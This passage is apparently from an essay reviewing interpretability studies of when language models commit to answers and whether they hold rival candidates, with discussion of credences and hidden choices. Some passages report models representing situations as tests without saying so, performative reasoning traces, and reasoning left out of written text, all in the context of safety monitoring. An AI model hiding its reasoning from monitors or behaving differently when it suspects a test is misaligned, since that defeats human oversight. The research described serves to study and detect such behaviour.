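As with "rabbit" and "habit", the second candidate was present in advance and determined the output once the first was removed. These candidates are also more than words, because each diagnosis leads to its own set of symptoms to ask about. Still, this is only one textbook case. In another medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model asked about chest pain, and features for two different heart conditions both promoted that question. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions or whether both sets of features happened to promote the same words.

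Candidates can also be kinds of response. When a user asked which sport an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays, one group of features favored naming a sport and another favored apologizing for not knowing, and the model apologized. When the researchers activated features that normally mark a familiar name, the model named a sport, apparently at random. They had to set these features far above their usual levels to get such effects, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

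### Beliefs about where a text comes from

A network may also need to represent several possible sources of the text so far. If "The test came back" could concern a patient or a batch of steel, the best prediction of the next word depends on how likely each is.

Ray, Riechers and Shai, in a 2026 post for the research group Simplex, begin with two coins. Suppose coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin B 20 per cent. Someone picks a coin at random and keeps flipping it. After h heads and t tails, the probability that it is coin A is

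P(A) = 0.8ʰ × 0.2ᵗ / (0.8ʰ × 0.2ᵗ + 0.2ʰ × 0.8ᵗ)

This is 0.5 before the first flip, 0.8 after one head and 0.94 after two. A belief state is a distribution of this kind over possible hidden causes, revised with every new token.

A belief state can contain more information than the next-token distribution, because two situations can have the same next-token distribution but different probabilities for longer sequences. In the game above, the first flip has a 0.5 chance of heads, the same as with a coin known to be fair. But the chance of two heads in a row is 0.34 in that game (half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04) and 0.25 with the fair coin.

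To see whether networks keep this extra information, researchers train small ones on sequences from an artificial process whose hidden states they know. One such process, Mess3, moves randomly among three hidden states and produces one of three tokens at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. The possible sets of probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a linear map could recover this fractal from a trained network's internal activations.

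Ray and colleagues then mixed two sources. Each training sequence came from one of two versions of Mess3, chosen at random and never switched. An ideal observer now has to track six hidden states, three for each version. Its belief about each one is a product:

belief in a hidden state = probability of its source × probability of that state within the source

All six numbers can be substantial as long as the tokens fit both versions. As evidence for one version builds, the three numbers for the other shrink together towards zero.

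A linear map from the trained network's hidden states recovered the ideal beliefs on new sequences with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The six probabilities add up to 1, so five of them can vary independently, while only two can in a distribution over three tokens. The hidden states therefore contained distinctions that the next-token probabilities could not express, even though training scored only the next token. This may be because later positions read from earlier hidden states through attention, so training can favour storing information that becomes useful a few tokens later.

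The same readout gave an R² of 0.45 on an untrained network, so some apparent structure is present in any network that has processed the tokens. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, learned features and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found responses to pictures of people. Here, the gap between 0.45 and the trained network's 0.985 means that structure present without training can't explain most of the result.

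But an intervention would be a stronger test than a linear readout. It would move the hidden state from one belief to another and check that the predictions for later tokens change as the formula requires. The sources are also tiny compared with the ones behind real text. Ray and colleagues expect language models to track a great many overlapping sources, but have shown this only for two artificial ones.

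A belief state also differs from a set of continuations. The belief that a coin is probably coin A implies a probability for every future sequence of flips without containing any of those sequences. Similarly, a network could assign probabilities to many different continuations by representing a few possible causes of the text so far, without working out any of the continuations in advance.

### Tasks in parallel and roads not taken

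Examples in a prompt can define a task without naming it. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "Japan, Tokyo", "Brazil, real", "Egypt, Cairo" and "Sweden, krona", then ends with "India". Half of the examples match a country with its capital and half with its currency. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models similar mixed prompts in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The models put probability on the answers to several tasks in a single step. Larger models handled more tasks at once, and their probabilities more closely matched the mixture of tasks in the prompt.

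Unusually, the output alone supports a limited form of the processing claim here. Answers from separate runs may come from separate computations, but in this case a single pass through the network assigns high probabilities to both "New Delhi" and "rupee". Neither word is likely unless the network has looked up the right fact about India, so it must have done both lookups in that pass. The lookups are short, however, and the argument doesn't extend to answers that take many tokens to reach.

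For longer texts, *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the hidden states partway through a reasoning trace contain information about other answers the model might have reached. It reports that hidden states could predict the distribution of outcomes that resampling from that point would give, and that steering the models worked better at tokens where the outcome was still uncertain.

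They conclude that models implicitly represent the space of possible paths. The prediction result supports a weaker conclusion, because a hidden state, like a belief state, can indicate how often each answer will come up without containing a path to it. The steering result shows a causal effect, but it has a simpler explanation, since an evenly balanced choice is easier to change than a lopsided one, whatever the network represents.

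### Turning hidden states into text

With probes and features, researchers find only what they think to look for. Several tools from 2026 instead translate hidden states into words, which could in principle reveal competing candidates that nobody had anticipated.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the J-Lens, the relative of the logit lens mentioned earlier. It uses Jacobians, tables of how much a small change in each number of a hidden state would change each number later in the computation. Averaging these over many positions gives one fixed map per layer from hidden states to words that the model is ready to use. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the representations it finds to see how they affect the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the phrase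 "on its mind" for a word that the J-Lens picks out, even if the model never writes it.

Some of the averaged positions added noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a revised version, the J++ lens, which mostly discards the noisy groups and filters out spurious words. It was better at finding the intermediate results behind a model's answers, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

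A lens of this kind returns several words at once, but the list doesn't show whether they are rival thoughts or parts of one. "Rabbit" and "habit" are alternatives, while "rabbit", "carrot" and "hunger" could all belong to one intended line. Telling these cases apart takes a further experiment, such as suppressing one word and checking whether the others become more or less likely.

Natural Language Autoencoders describe a model's hidden states in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns a hidden state into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. In tests on three Claude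 models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing this in its output, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

A sentence can express that two candidates are rivals, for example that the model is undecided between two diagnoses, while a list of words can't. But the training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt accurately, and doesn't explicitly reward true or readable ones. A fluent description could therefore mention a rival that the network isn't using, or omit one that hardly affects the rebuilt vector. The describer is also a language model, so each description is one sample from a distribution of possible descriptions.

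According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full account of how networks work, and now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. The company already runs monitors that use tools for turning a network's activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may leave out more of the work.

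### How large the candidates are

The rival candidates shown to have effects have so far been small: an end word, a diagnosis, a choice between answering and apologising. They appeared where the text allowed more than one possibility and the model would soon have to use one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a rhyme word could be active a line before its use, the longest range among the cases with interventions. The evidence for rival sources of a text is that they can be read out well from small networks, while the evidence for rival tasks is mainly the output of a single step.

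These studies contain no comparable evidence for whole arguments. There is also reason to doubt that a network would hold two long arguments at once. An argument the model did not write has no written steps to build on, so the network would have to work out every step within a fixed number of layers. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' earlier finding that base models' calibration breaks down when they reason before answering.

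Still, the models in the rhyme experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and planning became stronger with size in the Qwen-3 tests. If current models solve longer problems internally, they may also represent longer alternatives. Researchers could test this with a problem that has two known methods of solution. They could have a model start on one method, search its hidden states for intermediate results that only the other method needs, and suppress those results. If this made the second method rarer among resampled continuations without changing how common the first was relative to any third method, the network would have been representing part of the second solution while it wrote the first.

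## Measuring when a model settles on an answer

A reasoning trace may discuss two answers before choosing one. The text alone can't show whether the model had already settled on one of them while it was writing about both. Researchers have therefore tried to locate commitment, the point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. To do this, they need a way to measure which answer the model prefers before it gives one.

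### A score for two answers

For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculate the preference from the model's own probabilities. They stop the text at some position, list the wordings that would count as each answer, and compute the probability that the model would write each wording next. Adding these up gives a total for "yes" and a total for "no". The score is the log-odds,

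δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and the share of "yes" in the two totals is 1 / (1 + exp(−δ)).

Suppose a model, halfway through its working, gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.0030 and "Verdict: Yes" 0.0007, while all the wordings of "no" add up to 0.0005. The total for "yes" is 0.0037, or 7.4 times the total for "no". The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.0, which means "yes" has 88 per cent of the combined probability (0.0037 / 0.0042). A score of 0 would mean an even split, and −2 would mean 88 per cent for "no".

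In this example, the model puts more than 99 per cent of the probability on other text, mostly the next line of working, so the score compares two unlikely events. It estimates which verdict the model would give if it answered immediately, which can differ from the verdict it would usually reach by finishing its work.

Zhang and colleagues define the point of commitment as the earliest position where the model's eventual answer leads by a score of at least 2 and then keeps the lead until that answer appears in the text. This point can only be identified afterwards, because the final answer must be known.

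### Tests on short sums

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was given 352 short problems to solve in a fixed five-line format. In the main version, the model adds four numbers in stages, writes whether the total is even or odd, and ends with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". The table shows the average number of tokens between the model committing to an answer and writing it. The last column comes from a rerun with more tightly controlled formats.

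| Problem | Answer appears at token | Lead in tokens | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 43 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Same, with a reworded prompt | 54 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Is the first sum larger than the second? | 37 | 31 | 13.7 |

In every version, the preference settled before the answer was readable, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the format. In the even-or-odd problems, the fourth line already contains "even" or "odd", which reveals the verdict, but the program reads the answer only from the last line. A lead of three or four tokens could be little more than the distance between that word and the final answer. The comparison problems are better evidence of early commitment, since the preference there settled about five tokens into the response.

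The model got 10 of the 64 comparison problems wrong. In eight of these, its preference settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before that answer appeared. The score tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

Before the model settled, its preference changed sides about four times per problem in the main version and nearly seven times with the reworded prompt. Many of the early preferences were close to guesses, so these changes don't necessarily show two answers competing. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops at the first position with a score of at least 2 in either direction and no recent change of side. In the even-or-odd problems, the rule nearly always stopped at the very start of the response, where the model already strongly favoured one answer before adding anything up. That answer matched the final one only about 52 per cent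 of the time.

### Why greedy continuations can't date a commitment

A simpler test would be to cut a text at some point, let the model continue, and see whether it reaches the same answer. But greedy decoding involves no random draws, so if the model uses it for both the original text and the continuation, it always reproduces the remaining tokens and reaches the same answer. The answers would match even if the model's preference had changed repeatedly until the last line.

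Random draws avoid this problem, but they measure how predictable the outcome is, not whether the network has already computed it.

### Trying to change the preference

If the network uses this preference to choose its answer, changing the preference should change the answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score from hidden states with a linear formula. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the true score within one version of the task, but only about 0.4 when they fitted the formula on other versions and applied it to the reworded prompt.

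They then pushed the hidden state at the latest position in a direction that should raise or lower the score. At the strongest setting, the score moved the intended way in 68 per cent of cases, but only by 0.12 on average. The average preference was 2.58 from an even split, so a shift of that size is like lowering an answer's share from 93 to 92 per cent. The preferred answer switched in 1.6 per cent of cases, and no final answer changed in a small test with full responses.

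A push this small could hardly have changed many answers, so the result doesn't show that the preference is irrelevant. The push may also have failed because later layers don't use the direction from which researchers can read the score. Targeting the attention heads that made the score easy to read worked no better than targeting random ones. The written sums also stayed in the text, so the model could have worked out the verdict from them again.

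*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a similar gap when Olmo 3 did longer additions. Probes could detect whether a column received a carried 1, but replacing hidden states with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 tests.

Disrupting a model's answer by removing information seems to be easier than making the model give a chosen alternative. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55 per cent of cases on the ProsQA puzzles. This suggests that the network uses something in that direction.

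### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe reads the hidden states so far and gives a probability for each of the four options.
- Forced answering ends the trace early and makes the model choose an option.
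- A text monitor, which is another language model, reads the trace and reports which option it is heading for, if any.

If the probe and the forced answer identify the final choice long before the monitor can, the trace does not show the answer the model already favors. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers also measured how much the probe and the monitor differed in how fast their accuracy rose over a trace, with 0 meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so GPT-OSS's reasoning on hard questions was less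 clearly tied to its text.

In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90 per cent from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python, the probe's confidence reached about 90 per cent for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that Python 3 works differently, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's prediction. High probe confidence therefore does not show that the model has committed to an answer, because later reasoning can still overturn it.

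The probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU. Reconsideration, backtracking and realisations made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5 per cent in the rest. Boppana and colleagues infer that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. The inference holds better for whole traces than for single sentences, since they found no consistent order between a shift in the probe and a sentence expressing doubt, and the results changed with the size of the window they searched.

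Which questions are easy also depends on the model. The final MMLU answer was generally readable earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. A small model may need its trace to answer a question that a larger one can answer from memory.

If the probe succeeds early, that could mean only that the answer is predictable from the hidden states, since researchers train the probe to predict it. The forced answers are stronger evidence because they show that the model can already produce the answer without the rest of the trace.

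### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded every change in its answer. They also made a smoothed record that ignores changes lasting only a few sentences. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in 32 per cent of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 reasoning tokens on average after the last change.

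Those averages include tasks where the model chooses a software tool from a list, which it almost always does immediately. The smoothed results vary widely between tasks. The first four rows are for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Answer never changes (%) | Reasoning written after the last change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8 | 56.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0 | 43.1 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 44.7 |
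| Maths with a numeric answer | 23.5 | 51.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 48.9 | 67.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.8 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 27.2 | 32.9 |

The paper's title describes the maths results poorly, since the answer changed at least once in about three quarters of the maths traces. Making Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning lowered its accuracy by 60 percentage points on maths and by 15 on multiple-choice questions.

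A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answer never changed on almost half of the questions, but accuracy was only 5 per cent. Many of the unchanged answers must have been wrong guesses that the reasoning failed to correct. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that when a model answered questions about images incorrectly, it had settled on its final option by the midpoint of the trace in 34 per cent of cases.

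The brief changes that smoothing removes may also matter. On AIME 2026, the answer changed about 14 times per trace in the raw record and twice in the smoothed one. In the raw record, 16 per cent of the reasoning came after the last change, compared with 33 per cent after smoothing. Datta and colleagues treat the brief changes as local instability, but they could also reflect close competition between answers. On maths problems, they recorded the most probable answer, which can switch back and forth when two answers are almost equally probable. The changes could also come from the interruption, if a model that has to answer right after writing "4" tends to repeat the 4.

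### One decisive sentence

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examines how a preference forms, using only traces where reasoning clearly helped and excluding every question the model could answer correctly at once. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, one sentence usually produced most of the rise in confidence, with an increase 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

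Before this jump, many traces passed through other answers, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.69. Separate traces for the same problem mostly passed through the same provisional answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 between two traces' sets, where 1 would mean identical sets. Noise from interrupting the model would be unlikely to produce the same answers so often. This supports the meaning claim, because it suggests that the model tends to reach a few specific rival answers to a given problem. But the rivals appear one after another, so the result doesn't show that the network holds them at the same time.

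The position of the jump differed more between models than between tasks. One of Google's Gemma models typically reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. Both could be right, because Scalena and colleagues left out the questions a model is most likely to settle immediately.

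They also tested whether the text after the jump still affects the answer by altering 20 per cent of the numbers in it. The answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent when they altered numbers before the jump. The comparison is uneven because altering the later numbers leaves the original working in place. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text.

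### When a forced answer misleads

All of these studies assume that a forced answer shows what the model prefers. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how a forced answer can differ from the one the model would reach by continuing. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would give the correct answer if stopped. At each point they inserted a sentence containing a claim to have found an error and a wrong answer.

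When the model was forced to answer right after this sentence, it was correct only 32 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of its answers repeated the wrong answer it contained. When the model could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 94 per cent of the time, the same as without the insertion. A change in forced answers can therefore be a reaction to the last sentence, and resampling is needed to tell whether the change will last.

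Without such interference, answers were usually stable. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where the model already had the correct answer, and all four kept it in 348 cases.

### Uncertainty along the trace

Uncertainty can also be tracked without forcing the model to answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They summarised each reasoning trace by its average uncertainty near the start, middle and end, how steeply uncertainty fell, and how closely the fall followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.81 on school maths problems. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from little better than guessing to 0.80.

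Uncertainty generally fell more steeply in traces that ended in a correct answer. For one model, the first 300 tokens were enough to predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, although 300 tokens may be most of the response to a school maths problem.

A slow fall in uncertainty could come from two answers staying close, unfamiliar wording, or a generally difficult problem. Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next token separately from uncertainty about the eventual answer, and found that next-token uncertainty provided most of the predictive power. Their method is therefore better at detecting that a trace is going wrong than at detecting rival answers.

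Older models show less sign of settling early. Preliminary experiments from 2025 tested five Qwen1.5 models, none trained in long reasoning, on simple three-option maths questions. Continuations sampled from partway through a trace usually reached the original answer, so the outcome was fairly predictable. But the experiments found no evidence that the models had the answer in advance. When forced to answer 60 to 80 per cent of the way through, the models did barely better than at the start, and linear probes were close to chance until the text had worked out the result.

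The probes may have failed partly because each one read a single token. When Boppana and colleagues tried single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1, the probes reached 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for a probe that combined information from many tokens. The forced answers don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that these models settled late.

### What the timing implies

If a model commits to an answer early, its later text is weak evidence that several answers are still competing. DeepSeek-R1 goes through the four meanings of "New World Order" at least three times, even though one of them has a probability above 90 per cent throughout. The losing options could still be present in the hidden states. In the rhyme experiment, "habit" took over only after researchers suppressed "rabbit", and a measure of the leading answer would miss a candidate like "habit". The trace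 would look the same without such a candidate, so evidence for it would have to come from inside the network.

If a model commits late, the trace helps determine the answer. The 60-point loss in maths shows that Qwen3-4B often could not have reached its answer without writing out the steps. Each step also depends on random draws, so a draw at a fork can help determine which answer the model gives. In these cases it is reasonable to treat the trace as part of the model's thinking, even if it is inaccurate about some of the reasons behind the answer.

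When a model appears to settle on an answer depends on which answers researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring only the word "yes" or "no", instead of the whole final line, changed the highest-scoring answer at up to 11 per cent of positions. Leaving out possible answers also affects the result. If researchers compare only "yes" and "no", one will lead even if the model is more likely to say that it can't tell.

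It is harder to measure when a model settles on an answer to an open-ended question, because it can settle one part of the answer well before another. A model recommending treatment for a patient might choose drugs over surgery almost at once, but choose which drug only in the last few lines of its trace. It would count as committing early if the possible answers were listed as "drugs" and "surgery", but late if each drug were listed separately.

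## Whether weighted continuations count as thoughts

Even if researchers knew exactly when a model settled on an answer and which alternatives its hidden states contained, people could still disagree about whether those alternatives were thoughts. After "The test came back", the example model gives "negative" a probability of 0.53. Someone who calls this a thought of strength 0.53 could mean at least three things.

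### Dispositions, thoughts and degrees of belief

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely in a cupboard, and someone who knows the capital of France is disposed to answer "Paris" even while asleep. An occurrent thought is one that a person is having now, such as the thought that a test was negative as they read the result. A credence, or degree of belief, is how confident someone is that a statement is true.

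A disposition to say something, a thought and a belief can each exist without the others. A person who replies "Fine, thanks" out of habit has a strong disposition to say it, perhaps without thinking or believing it. Someone can spend an hour daydreaming about winning the lottery while almost certain of losing. Most people are sure that 7 is odd, though few have thought about it today.

The next-token distribution describes the model's dispositions, since it gives the chance that the model will write each token. A loaded die can also have a 0.53 chance of landing on six, but nobody concludes from this that the die is thinking of a six. Treating a token's probability as the strength of an occurrent thought is a claim about what is happening inside the network, and it needs evidence from there, such as the "rabbit" and "habit" features.

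Reading a continuation's probability as a degree of belief partly conflicts with reading the distribution as many thoughts. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance usually has one opinion, about how likely rain is. It would be odd to describe this as a faint thought that it will rain alongside a stronger thought that it won't. A spread-out next-token distribution could similarly come from a single uncertain state.

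### From probabilities of tokens to confidence in statements

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether researchers are right to say that models have credences. The basic difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, so researchers need a rule for getting from these to credences, which apply to propositions, the things that sentences assert.

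They test three rules on the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities to the first word of its answer: "Yes" 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.15, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.03.

| Rule | Credence that Fincher directed it |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Add up every way of agreeing | 0.65 |
| Divide that sum by the total for agreeing and disagreeing | 0.76 |

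The first rule ignores "Absolutely", which means the same as "Yes". Under the second, agreement and disagreement add up to only 0.85. The third fixes this by leaving out every other word, but "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the statement. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it, because that would mean combining the 12 per cent chance of writing the word with the confidence it conveys. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, and there is no special reason to treat any one wording as the right one.

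The studies of commitment used the third rule to compute the share of "yes". This objection applies to treating that share as a measure of how strongly the model believes its answer, but not to using it to predict the answer, as the studies did.

Keeling and Street are more hopeful about sampling many answers from the full distribution at temperature 1. They accept that the shares of different answers might reveal credences, but say that nobody has explained why they would. The later finding that base models' answer shares often match their success rates provides part of an explanation, because training rewards shares that make good forecasts. But a printed table of rainfall statistics can also give good forecasts without having any beliefs.

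It is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Probes can often detect from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true, but a probe would also succeed if the model had something like desires that happened to line up with the truth. Even a belief-like representation might be all-or-nothing.

Whether a model has credences depends partly on what a credence is. On a behaviourist view, a credence is a convenient summary of an agent's consistent choices, so a model could have credences whatever went on inside it. On a mentalist view, it is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure models' confidence have the mentalist view in mind, since these researchers want to explain how models process questions and to train them to be honest about their own uncertainty. The claim that a model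 has many thoughts can be read in the same two ways. If a thought is only a disposition to write something, the claim is true but adds little to the output claim. The mentalist reading, on which thoughts have to explain the output, is much stronger and needs evidence about the network.

### The comparison with a chess engine

The description of a language model as a generator of many worlds also fits a chess engine. An engine scores each legal move, and softmax can turn the scores into probabilities. The games that could result from repeatedly drawing moves this way form a branching set, each with its own weight. Perhaps the description sounds profound for language models only because their branches are in English and readers find meaning in them.

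One reply is that a chess position is fully visible, while a text may not specify the situation it describes. "The test came back" might concern a patient or a batch of steel, so predicting the next word well requires weighing possible situations as well as possible words. But a poker program does something similar when it assigns probabilities to the cards an opponent may hold and revises them after each bet.

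A better reply is that a language model's continuations can make assertions, whereas chess moves can't. Continuations of "The test came back" assert that someone is ill or healthy, give reasons and contradict one another. People have thoughts with these contents, so it makes sense to ask whether a weight on such a continuation is a weight on a thought. This reply distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show that the model thinks. A library doesn't think, even though its books also contain contradictory assertions with reasons, and people borrow some more often than others.

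The comparison also raises a problem for the processing claim. A conventional chess engine works through many lines of play before it moves, and its programmers can print those lines with their scores. The evidence that it processes several continuations is therefore better documented than the evidence for any language model. Someone who doubts that the engine has many thoughts can't treat such processing as sufficient for thought. They would also have to ask what the network's internal candidates represent, since "rabbit" as the end of a line of verse has much less content than an argument.

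### A definition that rules language models out

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) begins with rock paper scissors. A user asks a chatbot to pick one of the three without saying which, and the chatbot replies that it has chosen. If it has, its probabilities for the next answer should concentrate on one option. Jahrens and Martinetz define a thought as hidden information, like this choice, that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. They intend the second condition to separate thoughts from reflexes, habits and character traits.

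They measure such information with conditional mutual information:

I(State; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | State, X)

X is all the text so far, including the model's own replies. Y is the model's next output, and State is its hidden states. H is entropy, so the formula gives how much learning the hidden states reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the text.

If a person chooses among the three options with equal probability, an observer who has only heard the conversation has log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the answer. An observer who could also read the person's mind would have none, so the formula gives 1.58 − 0 = 1.58 bits. With a language model, the text completely determines the hidden states, and the only randomness comes from drawing the token after the network has finished. Learning the hidden states therefore leaves the observer's uncertainty at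 1.58 bits, and the formula gives 1.58 − 1.58 = 0.

Jahrens and Martinetz give a second reason, which concerns training. The same opening can appear in many conversations, and the speaker then names rock in some and paper in others. A model minimises its loss by matching these proportions, so training makes it represent a population of speakers rather than any one of them. To fix this, they propose giving the model a random vector at the start of each conversation and training it to make the same unspoken choice whenever it receives the same vector.

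A model asked to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0 might factor the expression or use the quadratic formula. Until it has written which method it will use, it can't devote its computation to one without risking that sampling selects the other. This risk has been offered as a reason to think the model has to work on several approaches at once, but it could also prepare neither method and begin only after sampling has selected one.

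### Whether the definition excludes too much

The condition that excludes reflexes also excludes most reasoning, because the formula gives zero for every computation that the text determines, however elaborate. If someone multiplies 17 by 23 in their head and reliably gets 391, no thought took place by this measure, because anyone who knows the question can predict the answer. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" also fails the test because the network computed it from the text of the poem, even though suppressing the plan changed the line.

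The definition also applies to things that don't think, such as a shuffled deck of cards. The deck's order is hidden, affects which card comes up next and doesn't follow from anything visible on the table.

X also leaves out more for the person than for the model. For the person, X is only the conversation, not their memories, mood or anything else in their brain. For the model, X is everything that could make one run differ from another before the draw. If brains are deterministic and X included everything that had shaped a person's choice, the formula would give zero for the person too.

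Jahrens and Martinetz say that a model would fail to settle on one option even if deterministic thoughts counted. This claim relies on their argument about training, which is weaker for current models because later training often concentrates probability on a few answers. A model that always picks rock has settled on rock, though they would call it a bias. A network could also vary its choice between conversations by deriving it from the user's exact words, as a program derives random-looking numbers from a seed. It could then recompute the choice at every turn or read it from the stored keys and values. The formula would still give zero, but a user would find it hard to tell the result from a real choice.

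The formula does establish that a model can't hold different secrets in two conversations with identical text. So in a guessing game, a model can't make a random choice and keep it without writing something down.

Jahrens and Martinetz accept that a reasoning trace hidden from the user would let a model make such a choice and build on it, though only in words. They deny that fixing the computer's random draws in advance would do the same, because changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" could still change the answer when the choice had supposedly already been made.

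### What a guessing game can show

Shanahan and colleagues noted that regenerating a chatbot's final reply in a game of twenty questions can change the object it names. They inferred that the chatbot has no fixed object in mind. Jahrens and Martinetz report a similar case with ChatGPT, which claimed to have thought of an actor. When the user gave up, it named Keanu Reeves in two samples, but in another branch, when the user asked whether the actor was Keanu Reeves, it said no.

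Such a test needs more than one continuation, because a single game can look perfect even if the player has no secret. Suppose the possible objects are an apple, a pear and a plum. A player who has picked one at random says yes to "Is it the apple?" a third of the time. A player who has picked nothing can draw one at random when asked, answer as if that were the secret, and then forget it, which also gives a yes a third of the time. After a no, each player is equally likely to name the pear or the plum, so the two produce the same games with the same frequencies.

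*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) checked this by simulating a game in which one player guesses a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. Games took 5.92 guesses on average whether the host had fixed a number or drew a new one that fitted all its earlier answers. The average rose to 8.37 when a third host always chose the consistent answer that left the most numbers possible.

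Consistent answers therefore don't show that a host has a secret. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of twenty questions that a model loses as soon as it contradicts itself. A model with no secret object could pass if it kept track of its answers well enough. Contradictions are more informative, since a host that had a secret, remembered it and reported it accurately would produce none.

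### Tests with numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement, each model had to say whether its number was 1. Separate trials asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model picks one number and reports it honestly, the probabilities of a yes must add up to 1:

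Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σᵢ P(the number is i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less, so they denied nearly every number. Three came close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), one version of GPT-4o (1.09) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.20). A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model had picked a number, because a model that said yes to every number a tenth of the time would also reach 1. The GPT-4o figure also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

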